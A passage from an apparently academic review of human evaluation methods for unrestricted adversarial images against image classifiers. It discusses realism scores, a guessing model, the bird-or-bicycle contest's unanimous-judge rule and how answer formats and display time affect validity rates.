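These scores are hard to compare as they stand. Some count the workers who chose the attack image and others count those who caught it, and the perfect score is 50% in one format and 90% in another. A simple guessing model puts them on one scale. Suppose that viewers detect the attack image in a share $d$ of trials and guess at random in the rest. With two pictures, half of the guesses land on the attack image, so the share of trials $s$ in which viewers take it for the real one is

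$$s=\frac{1-d}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d=1-2s.$$

For stAdv, $d = 1 - 2 \times 0.4701$, or about 6%. Given the published margin, $d$ is between 2% and 10%. Workers spotted the generated digits 76.8% of the time, so $s$ is 23.2% and $d$ is about 54%.

| Images | Study | Shown beside | Taken as real ($s$) | Detected ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured photographs (no attack) | Zhang, Isola and Efros | Own original | 32.3% | 35% |
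| stAdv | Xiao and colleagues | Own original | 47.0% | 6% |
| cAdv, best setting | Bhattad and colleagues | Apparently mixed | 47.6% | 5% |
| tAdv, best setting | Bhattad and colleagues | Apparently mixed | 43.3% | 13% |
| Edited faces, strict setting | Qiu and colleagues | Own original | 39.1% | 22% |
| Edited faces, looser setting | Qiu and colleagues | Own original | 45.4% | 9% |
| Faces under the CW pixel attack | Qiu and colleagues | Own original | 30.3% | 39% |
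| Generated digits | Song and colleagues | Random real digit | 23.2% and 21.8% | 54% and 56% |
| Digits with large pixel changes | Song and colleagues | Random real digit | 7.1% and 12.4% | 86% and 75% |
| Generated digits | Dunn and colleagues | Random real digit | 24% | 52% |

The same reasoning works for the test with ten pictures. A worker who guesses misses the generated digit nine times out of ten, so the share of generated digits that escape detection is $0.9(1-d)$. An escape rate of 50% gives a $d$ of about 44%, fairly close to the 52% from the paired test of the same attack.

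This agreement is some evidence for the guessing model, because a plausible alternative fits less well. Perception researchers often assume that each picture looks fake to a varying degree and that the viewer picks the one that looks most fake. When fitted to the paired result, with impressions of fakeness that follow a bell curve, this alternative predicts that about 66% of the digits would escape in the test with ten pictures. The guessing model predicts 43%, which is somewhat closer to the observed 50%.

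The guessing model assumes that viewers either detect the attack image or guess, and never confidently mistake the real picture for the fake. The colourisation study contradicts the second assumption, since workers preferred some recoloured photographs to the originals. Such mistakes cancel correct detections. If workers detected stAdv in 20% of trials and were confidently wrong in 14%, the attack image would still score 47% and the model would still give $d$ = 6%. So $d$ is better read as detections minus confident mistakes. For the merganser photographs in the cAdv study, $d$ is −30%, which is impossible for a detection rate.

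Under the model, every missed fake also counts as evidence that the image was good, even though the worker may not have been looking. In the colourisation study, workers spotted 87% of the pictures with random colours, which gives a $d$ of 74% for fakes that were supposed to be obvious. If inattention explains all of the shortfall, the true detection rate for the network's own pictures would be about 48% rather than 35%. For stAdv, a similar correction would raise the rate from 6% to about 8%. The correction does not work if most workers click at random, and researchers cannot tell whether they did unless the study includes obvious fakes.

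### The picture used for comparison

The number $d$ also depends on which real picture workers compare with the attack image. If it is the attack image's own original, the two differ only where the attack changed something, so a worker can look for the difference and ask which version seems wrong. With a random real picture, the worker has to know what real pictures generally look like. In their map experiments, Isola, Zhu and colleagues paired real and fake images of different places to make the task harder, because they feared that workers would otherwise catch nearly every fake.

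The gap between 6% for stAdv and 54% for the generated digits is more convincing in one respect, because the stAdv images did well in the format that should make detection easier, while the digits did badly in the one that should make it harder. But the two-second display also helped the stAdv images, and distorting a detailed photograph is a different task from generating a digit from scratch. The figures therefore do not show that spatial attacks in general are harder to see than generative ones.

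A random comparison picture can also bring in preferences unrelated to the attack, as when workers compare a duck with a photocopier. *GANalyze* (2019), a study of generated images outside the attack literature, reduces this problem by pairing each generated image with a random real photograph of the same class, so that a duck is compared with another duck. The study also mixed 20 deliberately poor fakes into each series of 100 pairs to check that workers were paying attention.

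Neither kind of pair closely matches content moderation, the situation that gives this view its practical appeal. A moderator usually sees a single picture, without the original beside it or a warning that half the pictures are fake, so a paired test probably makes detection easier than it is at work. But a moderator can look for longer than two seconds, and an attacker may need to get many images through. If a moderator caught 6% of stAdv images, an attacker who uploaded a thousand could expect about 60 to be noticed, and a platform might need only one of those to start looking for the rest.

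## The view that every judge must be certain

Majority votes and realism scores are averages over many images, so a few doubtful pictures hardly change them. But a single picture can refute some claims. If an engineer says that a classifier never confidently mistakes a bird for a bicycle, one clear photograph of a bird that it confidently labels "bicycle" proves the engineer wrong. This proof depends on the photograph being clear, and on the strictest view of human checks, the photograph counts only if every judge is certain what it shows.

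The argument for this view is that an attacker who may submit any image has no reason to stick to typical birds, and the easiest way to get a "wrong" answer out of a good classifier is to find a picture whose label is debatable. Under a majority rule, a classifier is wrong if it gives the same answer as the two people in five who don't think a smudge is a bird. That seems unfair, and a well-designed classifier would decline to label such an image.

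There is some evidence that people who search for a classifier's mistakes collect doubtful pictures. *Defuse* (2021), which uses generated images to find a classifier's weak spots, reports that annotators agreed slightly less about digits and house numbers from the regions where the classifier went wrong, though agreement was still high overall. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes CATS4ML, a Google contest from early 2021 in which the problem looks much larger. Ten people looked through photographs that a machine had labelled with words such as "bird" or "nurse" and submitted those they thought it might have got wrong. Paid raters then judged whether each label fitted. For 38.5% of the 10,668 submissions, neither yes nor no received two-thirds of the judgments. For "bird" the share was just over half. The contest had no comparison set of ordinary photographs,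 so some of this doubt may come from the labels and not from the search, since it is hard to tell from one picture whether, for example, a dinner is a Thanksgiving dinner.

### Bird or bicycle

Brown and colleagues designed their contest to find classifiers that never make a confident mistake. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It may abstain on any attack image, but it must correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs, which rules out abstaining on everything. Attackers get the classifier's code and trained model, and each team may submit up to ten images a day. One confident mistake on an image that the judges accept breaks the defence. The first defence to last 90 days wins half the prize pool.

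In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) allow almost any method of making the image, and suggest photographing birds, combining pictures in an editor, or using 3D software or an image generator. They discard doubtful images to make the task "as easy as possible for the defenders", so that a defence's failure can't be blamed on an unclear image. They exclude a bird riding a bicycle because it is ambiguous, and an aerial view of a park because neither answer is obvious.

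### The judges' questions

At least three paid judges look at each image. They do not choose between "bird" and "bicycle". One question asks whether the image contains a bird, and a separate one asks whether it contains a bicycle, so a picture with both cannot pass as either. Each question has the same four answers:

- definitely yes
- not sure, but my best guess is yes
- not sure, but my best guess is no
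- definitely no

The two middle answers let a judge avoid committing to yes or no, and a single one of them is enough to reject the image. A judge who picks "definitely yes" must also be confident that no other judge will guess "no", and a judge who picks "definitely no" must be confident that no other judge will guess "yes".

Both questions cover depictions, such as toys, paintings and cartoons, as well as real objects, which makes the rule stricter. An image of a real bicycle with a cartoon bird on its frame fails, because no judge can say that it definitely contains no bird.

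Judges who rule out one class and see at least a possible example of the other then mark the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and answer true-or-false questions about it. The image counts only if every judge has answered "definitely yes" to one class and "definitely no" to the other, and the object also meets these conditions:

- It fills at least half of the image.
- It lies completely inside the frame.
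- Nothing covers any part of it.
- It is a real bicycle or a real, live bird, though a photorealistic rendering is acceptable.

A rotated photograph can therefore pass, unless the rotation pushes a wingtip out of the frame. A generated bird that looks like a photograph can also pass. A purple sparrow presumably passes too, since judges are not asked whether the image has been edited. The half-image condition is harder to apply. For example, a bicycle is mostly gaps, and Brown and colleagues do not say whether the space between the spokes counts.

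### Appeals and published answers

Each week the organisers publish the attack images they have received and send them to the judges. If the judges accept an image that breaks a defence, the defence's makers can appeal to a review board of researchers who helped organise the contest. The board can ask more judges or decide itself. Attackers can appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, because Brown and colleagues expect it to be easier to upload a similar image.

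Unequal rights of appeal make sense here because a wrongful rejection does an attacker little harm, while a wrongful acceptance ends a defence. Repeated attempts also make a wrongful acceptance more likely. A team that used its full allowance for 90 days would submit 900 images. If all of them were borderline and the judges wrongly accepted 1%, about nine would get through.

Judges could also make the opposite error and reject valid images, which could let a defence win the main prize without deserving it. Before paying the prize, the board must therefore review every attack image again and confirm that the ones the judges rejected were invalid. It may overrule the judges in exceptional circumstances, but must publicly explain why. Brown and colleagues also promise to release every image with each judge's answers and ID number, so outsiders could spot a judge who rejects nearly everything.

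Publishing the answers would not settle who should be a judge. In CATS4ML, 92% of the American raters said one picture showed a bird, while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. Three American judges might well have accepted the picture, but a single Indian judge would probably have been enough to reject it.

### Predicting other people's answers

In most labelling studies, workers report only what they see. Brown and colleagues also ask their judges to predict what other people will say, which can reveal doubts that a plain label hides. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give the example of an image that every annotator thinks is 51% likely to belong to one class and 49% likely to belong to another. Asked for a single label, they all name the first class, and the result looks like complete agreement. A judge in the bird-or-bicycle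 contest who was this unsure would expect somebody to disagree, and so could not honestly answer "definitely".

The prediction also catches pictures that are clear only to an expert. A birdwatcher may be certain that a distant grey shape is a heron but expect other judges to hesitate. None of the four answers suits her well, because "definitely yes" implies a prediction she doesn't believe and the other three misstate her own view. This does no harm in the contest, which needs only the rejection. A researcher who wanted to know why judges had rejected an image would do better to ask about their own certainty and their prediction separately.

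Another advantage of predictions is that researchers can check them without knowing the true class. If a judge often answers "definitely yes" to images that other judges doubt, that judge is overconfident, and the published answers would show it.

People seem to be moderately good at predicting how others will label an image. Collins, Bhatt and Weller had 248 people label small CIFAR10 photographs, mostly ones that earlier workers had disagreed about. They asked each person for one or two likely labels with probabilities, and told them to consider how 100 other workers might respond. The spread of answers from about six people per image correlated at 0.6 with the spread among about 51 earlier workers who had each given a single label.

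*Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways of asking 1,960 workers about the emotion in a face. The best was to have workers tick every label that they thought others would choose. This predicted how the whole crowd would answer as accurately as ordinary single labels did, with 40% fewer workers. When workers had to put a probability on each label, they concentrated it on too few labels. Brown and colleagues' question is closer to the format that worked, since a judge has to consider whether anyone would answer differently, not how many would. But people may be slower to imagine disagreement about a bird than about the emotion in a face, which is openly a matter of opinion.

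As in a majority vote, mistakes that everyone shares will still get through, because judges who all misidentify a tiger shark in the same way will rightly expect each other to agree. Predictions can help here if researchers use them differently. Prelec, Seung and McCoy choose the answer that proves more popular than people predicted. Suppose 40% of workers recognise the tiger shark and expect 40% of people to do so, while the other 60% name the wrong species and expect only 10% to say "tiger shark". The average prediction for "tiger shark" is then

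$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 22\%.$$

Since 40% actually give that answer, the method picks it. MIT reports that the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority votes in tests that included state capitals and dermatologists' diagnoses. Brown and colleagues' rule would discard the shark unless all the judges shared the mistake.

### The price of certainty

A rule this strict rejects many images that people can recognise. In the study by Song and colleagues, all five workers agreed on only about half of the attack images, varying somewhat by dataset, whereas majority votes confirmed the intended label for most of them. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness, because one worker's slip is enough to break unanimity. The contest's conditions on size, framing and cover would have excluded still more images.

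This hardly matters in the contest itself, because an attacker whose image fails can make another and needs only one success. It matters a lot to a researcher measuring how often an attack keeps the intended label, because a low validity rate could mean either that the attack changed the class or that the judges were hard to satisfy.

The losses can also be uneven. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), a set of visual puzzles made from generated images, kept an image only if two experts agreed on which side of the puzzle it belonged. This rule removed 30.2% of the images overall, but some concepts, such as spirals that curl clockwise or anticlockwise, lost so many that the researchers could not make the planned number of puzzles. An attack study that used the same rule could end up with many 8s and very few 1s.

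Another objection is that two classes are too few. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can tell them apart reliably and classifiers can already label ordinary photographs of them perfectly, though the task is hard to solve without machine learning. A classifier that fails at something this easy is unlikely to be safe on a harder task. But the questions do not extend well to ImageNet, where a judge would have to rule out 999 other classes, including several kinds of shark. Even "bird" turned out to be less clear than it sounds. After CATS4ML's first round, a different group of raters looked at 8,326 of the submissions, chosen because people had disagreed with each other or with a classifier. These raters were also asked a new question, whether a machine's answer was right. The verdict changed for 35.8% of them. Only 15 went from a clear yes to a clear no or the other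 way, and all the other changes were into or out of "ambiguous". If that pattern is general, the class of an accepted image is fairly secure, but which images a strict rule accepts depends heavily on the judges and the wording of the question.

The most serious problem with the rule is that it leads to underestimating what an attacker can do. One of Brown and colleagues' examples of a dangerous error is a self-driving car's confident prediction that nobody is in front of it. A real pedestrian may be half hidden by a parked car, but a picture of that scene would fail the contest's conditions. So would many of the cropped or bordered frames that a film pirate might use to get past a copyright filter. Brown and colleagues could fairly reply that they are setting a minimum standard. An attack that succeeds under their rule is very strong evidence against a classifier, but a defence that survives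 is much weaker evidence in its favour, because attackers outside the contest can use the pictures the judges would have rejected.

### After the warm-up

The contest was to begin once someone had beaten a warm-up of three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. These needed no judges, because each altered photograph kept its original label. Even with the least confident fifth of its answers excluded, an ordinary ImageNet classifier was right on less than 5% of the images from either pixel attack, compared with 92% of the rotated and shifted images. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a classifier that scored 100% on all three attacks. The organisers said they were checking the result and preparing to launch the full contest.

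The contest proposed by Brown and colleagues seems never to have opened, and its code repository has not changed since September 2020. The organisers did use the judges' rules to build their own set of bird and bicycle photographs, keeping only those that every judge found obvious. But the rules were written for attackers trying to get borderline images accepted, and apparently no attacker ever tested them.

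Later attack studies mostly used weaker rules. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) gave each generated image to three workers, the minimum number in the contest, but took the majority vote, which matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. CATS4ML required only two-thirds agreement. Fazlija and colleagues cite the contest proposal but use the most common label, so an edited image of a bird would count as keeping its class even if only 51% of people still recognised the bird.

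Researchers more often require unanimity when choosing clear examples. *DiSCO* (2026), a defence that rewrites prompts to stop image generators from producing unsafe pictures, needs reference images that are plainly safe or plainly unsafe. Three annotators labelled 562 generated images and could mark any of them "uncertain". All three agreed, with none marking "uncertain", on 413 images (73%), and the researchers drew their reference images from those.

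## Answer options: fixed lists, "none of these" and free labelling

A study's answer options affect how likely the same image is to count as valid. Suppose an attacker asks a generator for a beagle and gets a brown smear with something like an ear. A worker asked "Is this a beagle?" may well say yes. Almost everyone will pick "beagle" if the choice is between "beagle" and "teapot". But a worker describing the image in their own words might write "mud".

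Researchers have five main formats to choose from:

| Format | What can go unnoticed | Mistakes it can add |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this a cat?" | The picture fits another class just as well | Workers say yes because the question suggests it |
| Intended class or classifier's answer | The picture shows both, neither or some third class | Lucky guesses, right half the time |
| Full list of classes | The picture shows nothing recognisable | Lucky guesses, and slips between similar names |
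| Full list with an escape option | Faint signs of a class, when workers give up instead of guessing | Cautious workers reject readable pictures |
| Free labelling | A change of breed, if "dog" counts as correct for every breed | Correct but broad answers count as misses, if "dog" does not count |

### How much guessing adds

Suppose workers recognise 70% of an attack's images and cannot make out the other 30%. If they must choose from $k$ options and guess evenly when they are stuck, the share of answers that match the intended label is

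$$0.7+\frac{0.3}{k}.$$

If workers recognise the intended class in 70% of images and guess at random on the rest, they will on average choose the intended class for 85% of images when given two options and 73% when given ten. If they also have a "none of these" option and always use it instead of guessing, the share is 70%. The images are equally good in all three cases.

Majority voting removes most lucky guesses from a study with ten options but none from a study with two. When nobody can make out an image, the chance that at least three of five workers choose the intended label is 0.9% with ten options and 50% with two. The validity rate is therefore about 70% with ten options and still 85% with two. Hiring more workers does not help in the two-option study, because even with 501 workers, a majority would guess the intended label half the time. If researchers instead accept the most common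 answer, even without a majority, and break ties at random, guessing workers are equally likely to select any of the ten classes, and the ten-option rate goes back up to 73%.

If workers really do guess evenly, researchers can work backwards from the measured share of matching answers, $s$, to the share of images that workers recognised, $r$:

$$r=\frac{ks-1}{k-1}.$$

A score of 85% with two options then correctly gives 70%. But the assumption that workers guess evenly among the options is doubtful. A damaged 7 probably still has a long stroke, so a worker who cannot read it may avoid 0 and 8 and pick 7 more than one time in ten. If stuck workers pick the intended digit 40% of the time, 82% of all answers match, and about 80% of the images pass a majority vote of five workers. If they pick it 60% of the time, 88% of the answers match and 90% of the images pass. Voting therefore exaggerates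 the effect of a hint like the stroke once it persuades more than half of the stuck workers.

The hint can also point to the wrong class, since an attack may leave traces of its target class. Suppose workers choose only between the intended class and the target class, and pick the intended one 20% of the time when they can't recognise the image. Then 76% of answers match the intended class, and 72% of images pass the vote. The correction formula would put the recognised share at 52%, below the true 70%.

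### Guessing what a machine saw

The best evidence on how much hints can influence people's answers comes from a dispute among psychologists. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out the wrong labels that classifiers give to adversarial images. Many of their pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier labels with high confidence as, say, a bagel or a pinwheel. They told MTurk workers that a machine had looked at each picture and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

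In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, 200 people saw 48 fooling images. Each image came with two labels, the machine's own and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of people chose it more often than chance. For 45 of the 48 images, people preferred the machine's label. Seven more experiments changed the pictures and the options. Most had 200 participants each, before exclusions for clicking through too fast or not finishing.

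Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. They objected to the measure that Zhou and Firestone had emphasised, the share of people who did better than chance. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses blindly will match the machine about once. Anyone with two matches therefore counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of the people with one match. By that measure, a blindfolded group would show about 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people and machine agreed, which gives a much less striking picture:

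| Pictures | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
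| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits, without the original one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels chose the machine's label for as many as half of the images. In the first experiment, agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Much of the agreement on the other images came from a few easy ones, such as a "chainlink fence" image that looks like a chainlink fence.

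The altered digits show how much the answer options can change the conclusion. Zhou and Firestone took them from the attack paper *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which included its own human study. Workers in that study could name any digit, and they gave the original one about 90% of the time as long as the attack had changed no more than about 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone removed the original digit from the options, and people then slightly favoured the machine's wrong answer. The two results are compatible because an image can clearly be a 4 and still look a little like a 7.

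*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) uses a similar design with briefly shown photographs. In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong classes, one of them the attacker's target. They chose the target more often, whereas they should have chosen both classes equally often if the attack had only made the photograph harder to see. This condition cannot produce a validity rate because neither option was correct, but a labelling study could use it on the pictures that fail, to find out which wrong class people favour.

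### Easy and tempting alternatives

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the first, 200 people saw ten of the fooling images with four labels each, one of which was the machine's. For half of the people, the researchers drew the other three labels at random from Zhou and Firestone's 48. For the other half, they picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the machine had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

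Agreement with the machine was 49.8% with the random labels and 28.5% with the tempting ones, against a chance level of 25%. A later experiment used 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten classifiers. Agreement was again well above chance with random labels but slightly below chance with tempting ones.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated the problem, so one of their experiments offered the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for the bagel-like image. Agreement fell from 74% to 62% but stayed above chance. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the classifier gave its first choice over 99% confidence, so its second choice need not be the label people find most tempting. That seems right, but they chose their own alternatives by eye to be hard, so 28.5% is probably close to the lowest score that any set of four labels could produce for those ten pictures.

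The correction for even guessing gives inconsistent estimates here. It would imply that people recognised 48% of the fooling images with two labels to choose from, 33% with four random labels, 8% with 48 labels and 5% with four tempting labels. The ten images in the four-label tests came from the same set of 48, and shortening the list did not make them easier to recognise.

A better explanation, close to the one Dujmović and colleagues give, is that people rule out labels that clearly do not fit and guess among the rest. Suppose they recognise 7% of the images outright and, for the others, can rule out each random label 45% of the time. These values reproduce the 74% agreement with two labels and the 10% with 48. They also predict 47% with four random labels, close to the measured 49.8%. If workers could rule out labels equally often for the unrecognisable images in the earlier example,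 92% of answers would match the intended label with two options and 75% with ten, although workers would still recognise only 70% of the images.

Unlike a fooling image, an unrestricted adversarial example is supposed to show its intended class clearly, but the lesson about alternatives still applies when it fails to. If an attack turns a picture of a volcano into an orange curve, a worker who has to choose between "volcano" and "photocopier" will pick "volcano", and the picture will pass. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking as if it *is* that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A forced choice measures whether an image looks like its class, but most claims about validity depend on whether it appears to be a real instance of that class.

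### Accepting a label and choosing one

A yes-or-no question removes the need to choose alternative labels. *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set of pictures made with a diffusion model, used two such questions to check its labels. The first gave MTurk workers the name of the intended object and asked whether they could recognise it in the picture. They were told that its background, texture, material or style might be rare. The second asked whether the object in the picture could be used as the named one, which would rule out, for instance, a cake in the shape of a shoe. Before starting, workers practised on two images with the correct answers provided.

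People say yes to too many labels. ImageNet's creators collected photographs by searching the web for each class name, then showed workers a grid of the results and asked which ones contained that object. The workers did not know what the other classes were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated this task on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, but asked about the official label and the top five predictions of ten classifiers, or about 14 different labels per photograph. About nine workers judged each photograph-label pair.

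Workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs, and at least half as often for more than 70%. Some of these extra labels were correct, because more than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from two or more classes. But even when workers thought a photograph showed a single object, they often accepted several labels for it, sometimes as many as ten.

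Tsipras and colleagues then gave new workers a short list of the most plausible labels for each photograph. These workers had to pick one label for each object and say which object was the main one. They selected far fewer labels for the main object than before when they could compare the options side by side, so lack of knowledge cannot explain all of the earlier confusion. Someone who sees only the label "rifle" has no reason to wonder whether "assault rifle", another ImageNet class, would fit the picture better.

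In an attack study, a high rate of yes answers to the intended label is weak evidence that the classifier is wrong. If 80% of workers agree that a picture shows a beagle, 80% of another group might agree that it shows a basset hound, which could be the classifier's answer. Researchers can check this by asking a second group about the classifier's label. The bird-or-bicycle contest had a question for each class for the same reason. Using separate groups would reveal overlapping labels but not which label workers prefer, because neither group sees both.

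### "Both" and "neither"

To find labelling mistakes in popular datasets, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, asked workers about the official label and a classifier's predicted label in one question. They first used software to flag items where the two labels differed. MTurk workers then saw each flagged picture next to example pictures of the two classes, and said whether it belonged to one, the other, both or neither. The interface showed the two classes in random order so that workers could not tell which was the official label. Five workers judged each picture.

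Checking attack images is nearly the same task, since a classifier disagrees with a label on these pictures too. If the intended label replaces the official one, the four answers separate outcomes that a two-way choice would combine. "Intended class" means the attack worked. "Classifier's class" means the picture changed class or the generator drew the wrong thing. "Both" means the picture kept its intended class but the classifier's answer was also correct, so it was not fooled. "Neither" means the picture lost its intended class and the classifier was also wrong.

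The "both" and "neither" options made a considerable difference on ImageNet but little on CIFAR-10. Of 5,440 flagged ImageNet photographs, a majority of workers confirmed the official label for 2,524 and preferred the classifier's label for 1,428. They answered "both" for 597 and "neither" for 293. Without those two options, workers would have had to choose between two right answers or two wrong ones for 890 photographs, 16% of the total. Of the 275 flagged CIFAR-10 pictures, four got a majority for "neither" and none for "both".

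Offering more answer options also splits the vote. Another 598 of the ImageNet photographs got no majority for any answer. Northcutt and colleagues counted these as errors in the official label because fewer than three workers had confirmed it. An attack study with the same rule would count such images as invalid, though some might still show the intended class, for example if two workers chose it, two chose "both" and one made a mistake.

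Workers also don't always choose "neither" when they should. One photograph had the official label "tick", and the software suggested "scorpion". Workers chose "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which belongs to a different order of arachnids. They seem to have picked the closest label, as people did in the fooling-image experiments, even though this time they could have answered "neither".

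### How workers use an escape option

When labellers choose from a full list of classes, they are usually given one extra option for images they can't classify. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by distorting an image until people can no longer recognise it, while the classifier still gives the correct label. Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images and could answer "cannot tell", and the paper reports how often they did so as the distortion increased.

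At the strongest distortion, they named the right class 8% of the time and answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed at random among the ten classes, their score would have roughly doubled, to about 17%. These figures come from only 12 answers, so they are rough at best.

The medium distortions show more about how people answer when they are unsure. At one level, seven of 19 answers were correct, seven were "cannot tell" and five were wrong, so people sometimes name the wrong class even when they could opt out. The wrong answers help to estimate how many of the correct ones were lucky guesses. Someone who guesses evenly among ten classes is wrong nine times for every time they are right, so five wrong guesses would come with about 0.6 correct ones on average. Most of the seven correct answers were therefore probably real recognition, unless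 partial cues in the pictures made guesses more likely to be right.

Some people will choose an escape option even for pictures that are fine. In Borji's pilot, participants answered "cannot tell" for 7% of the untouched CIFAR-10 pictures. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* splits the task into two questions, first whether the picture is a digit and then, if so, which one. Workers accepted only 97.4% of ordinary MNIST pictures as digits. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and allow for it, by running the same question on clean images.

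The wording of the button also matters, because "cannot tell" means the worker is unsure what the picture shows, while "none of these" means the picture matches no listed class. If an attack turned a CIFAR-10 horse into a clear zebra, a careful worker would choose "none of these" but might hesitate over "cannot tell". Song and colleagues' "N/A" button and Kollovieh and colleagues' "Other / I don't know" button each cover both cases. One button is enough for a validity rate, since the picture fails either way. With two, researchers could see whether the attack is making pictures unrecognisable or turning them into something else.

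In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group labelled 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled a strong classifier, along with the clean version of each. They had to name a CIFAR-10 class for every picture, but also marked their confidence as "Low" or "Higher". Researchers can therefore calculate one rate from all the answers and another from only the confident ones. The gap between the two shows how much of the result depends on guesses and hints.

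### Naming the picture without a list

Free labelling almost eliminates lucky guesses, because people are unlikely to write "volcano" by chance. It also removes the hints that a list provides. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily have named the machine's labels without some idea of the options. When they replaced the task of guessing the machine's label with the question "What is this?", people still chose from the 48 labels, so the experiment tested the effect of the wording but not of the list.

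Zhou and Firestone defend using a list by pointing out that a classifier doesn't label freely either, but picks the best match from a fixed vocabulary. This is a good reason to give people the same list when comparing them with a classifier, but a weaker one when trying to find out what a picture shows. They also note that people often know roughly what to expect. A driver looking at a speed-limit sign knows it will show a number, so a list of numbers is fairly realistic there, whereas a moderator opening an uploaded photograph has no such list.

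The main difficulty with free text is matching answers to classes. Suppose 100 people see a clear photograph of a Lhasa apso, a small long-haired dog that has its own ImageNet class. Five write "Lhasa apso", 85 write "dog" and ten name some other breed. If only the exact name counts, 5% of the answers are correct. This rises to 90% if broader terms also count, and to 100% if every kind of dog counts. But Tsipras and colleagues count 130 dog classes in ImageNet. If an attack turned the Lhasa apso into a different breed, most people would still write "dog", and the image would pass under either of the two looser rules.

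Other mismatches don't depend on expertise. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", which most people would consider the same. It also has "maillot", which hardly anyone would write for a swimsuit. People may also name the wrong object. Some photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, mostly show a man in military uniform, so a viewer would probably write "soldier".

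Researchers can limit the problems that vocabulary causes in free labelling by deciding which words count for each class before they see the answers. Applying the same rules to a control set of clean images shows how many of the misses come from vocabulary. This control cannot detect a change that the rules don't cover, such as one breed becoming another.

### Faces, digits and ImageNet

When a study of faces has only two classes, asking workers to pick from the full list is the same as asking them to choose between the intended class and the classifier's answer. Lucky guesses are most common in this case and voting does not remove them, so a "none of these" option matters most here. Song and colleagues reported validity rates of 91.1% for faces and 85.2% for MNIST digits. If workers had ignored the "N/A" button and guessed evenly whenever they were stuck, the share of faces they recognised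 would be only about 82%, while the share of digits would still be about 85%. The faces therefore did better than the digits only if workers used the button, and a count of the "N/A" answers for faces would largely settle whether they did. A study could also ask about each class separately, so that a face that could be either does not have to count as one or the other.

For the ten digits, a full list with a "none of these" option works well because everyone knows the names, the buttons fit on a screen, and lucky guesses add little. The correction for even guessing would lower Dunn and colleagues' 80% only to about 78%. A yes-or-no question would be worse, since a worker might accept the same sloppy figure as a 4 and as a 9. Free labelling would add little, except that some people might read a distorted 2 as the letter Z.

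ImageNet has too many classes for a full list, and workers accept too many labels when asked yes-or-no questions. Northcutt and colleagues' four answer options are probably the best starting point, together with example photographs for workers who do not know the classes. If the classifier's answer is absurd, such as "banana" for a burger, the question is too easy, and researchers should add a wrong label for something with similar colours and shapes to the picture. They also need clean photographs for comparison. When Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to choose the main object in ordinary ImageNet photographs, they chose the official label only about 80% of the time, even though it was on the short list. If workers chose the intended label for 75% of an attack's images on a similar question, the attack might have barely affected how recognisable those images were.

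When a classifier confuses two of ImageNet's 24 terriers, ordinary workers will not reliably identify the right one in any of these formats. Researchers who cannot hire experts could count only the attacks that change the classifier's prediction to a very different class, such as from a dog to a vehicle. A label as general as "dog" is then precise enough, and even free labelling becomes practical, but the validity rate covers only those attacks.

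## How long people look at the image

Workers may answer differently if they see each picture for one second rather than for as long as they like. A short display tends to have opposite effects on the two main kinds of study. It makes an attack look better in a realism study, because workers who only glance at a pair of pictures are less likely to spot a smeared edge or an odd colour, so the attack image passes as real more often. It makes an attack look worse in a labelling study, because a damaged picture is harder to name at a glance, so fewer answers match the intended label.

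Showing an image only briefly can occasionally make workers more likely to choose the intended label. If an attack keeps a dog's outline but gives it the coat of a different breed, a worker who sees the image briefly may notice only the outline and choose the intended breed. Someone with more time would see that the coat is wrong.

### Flaws that take time to find

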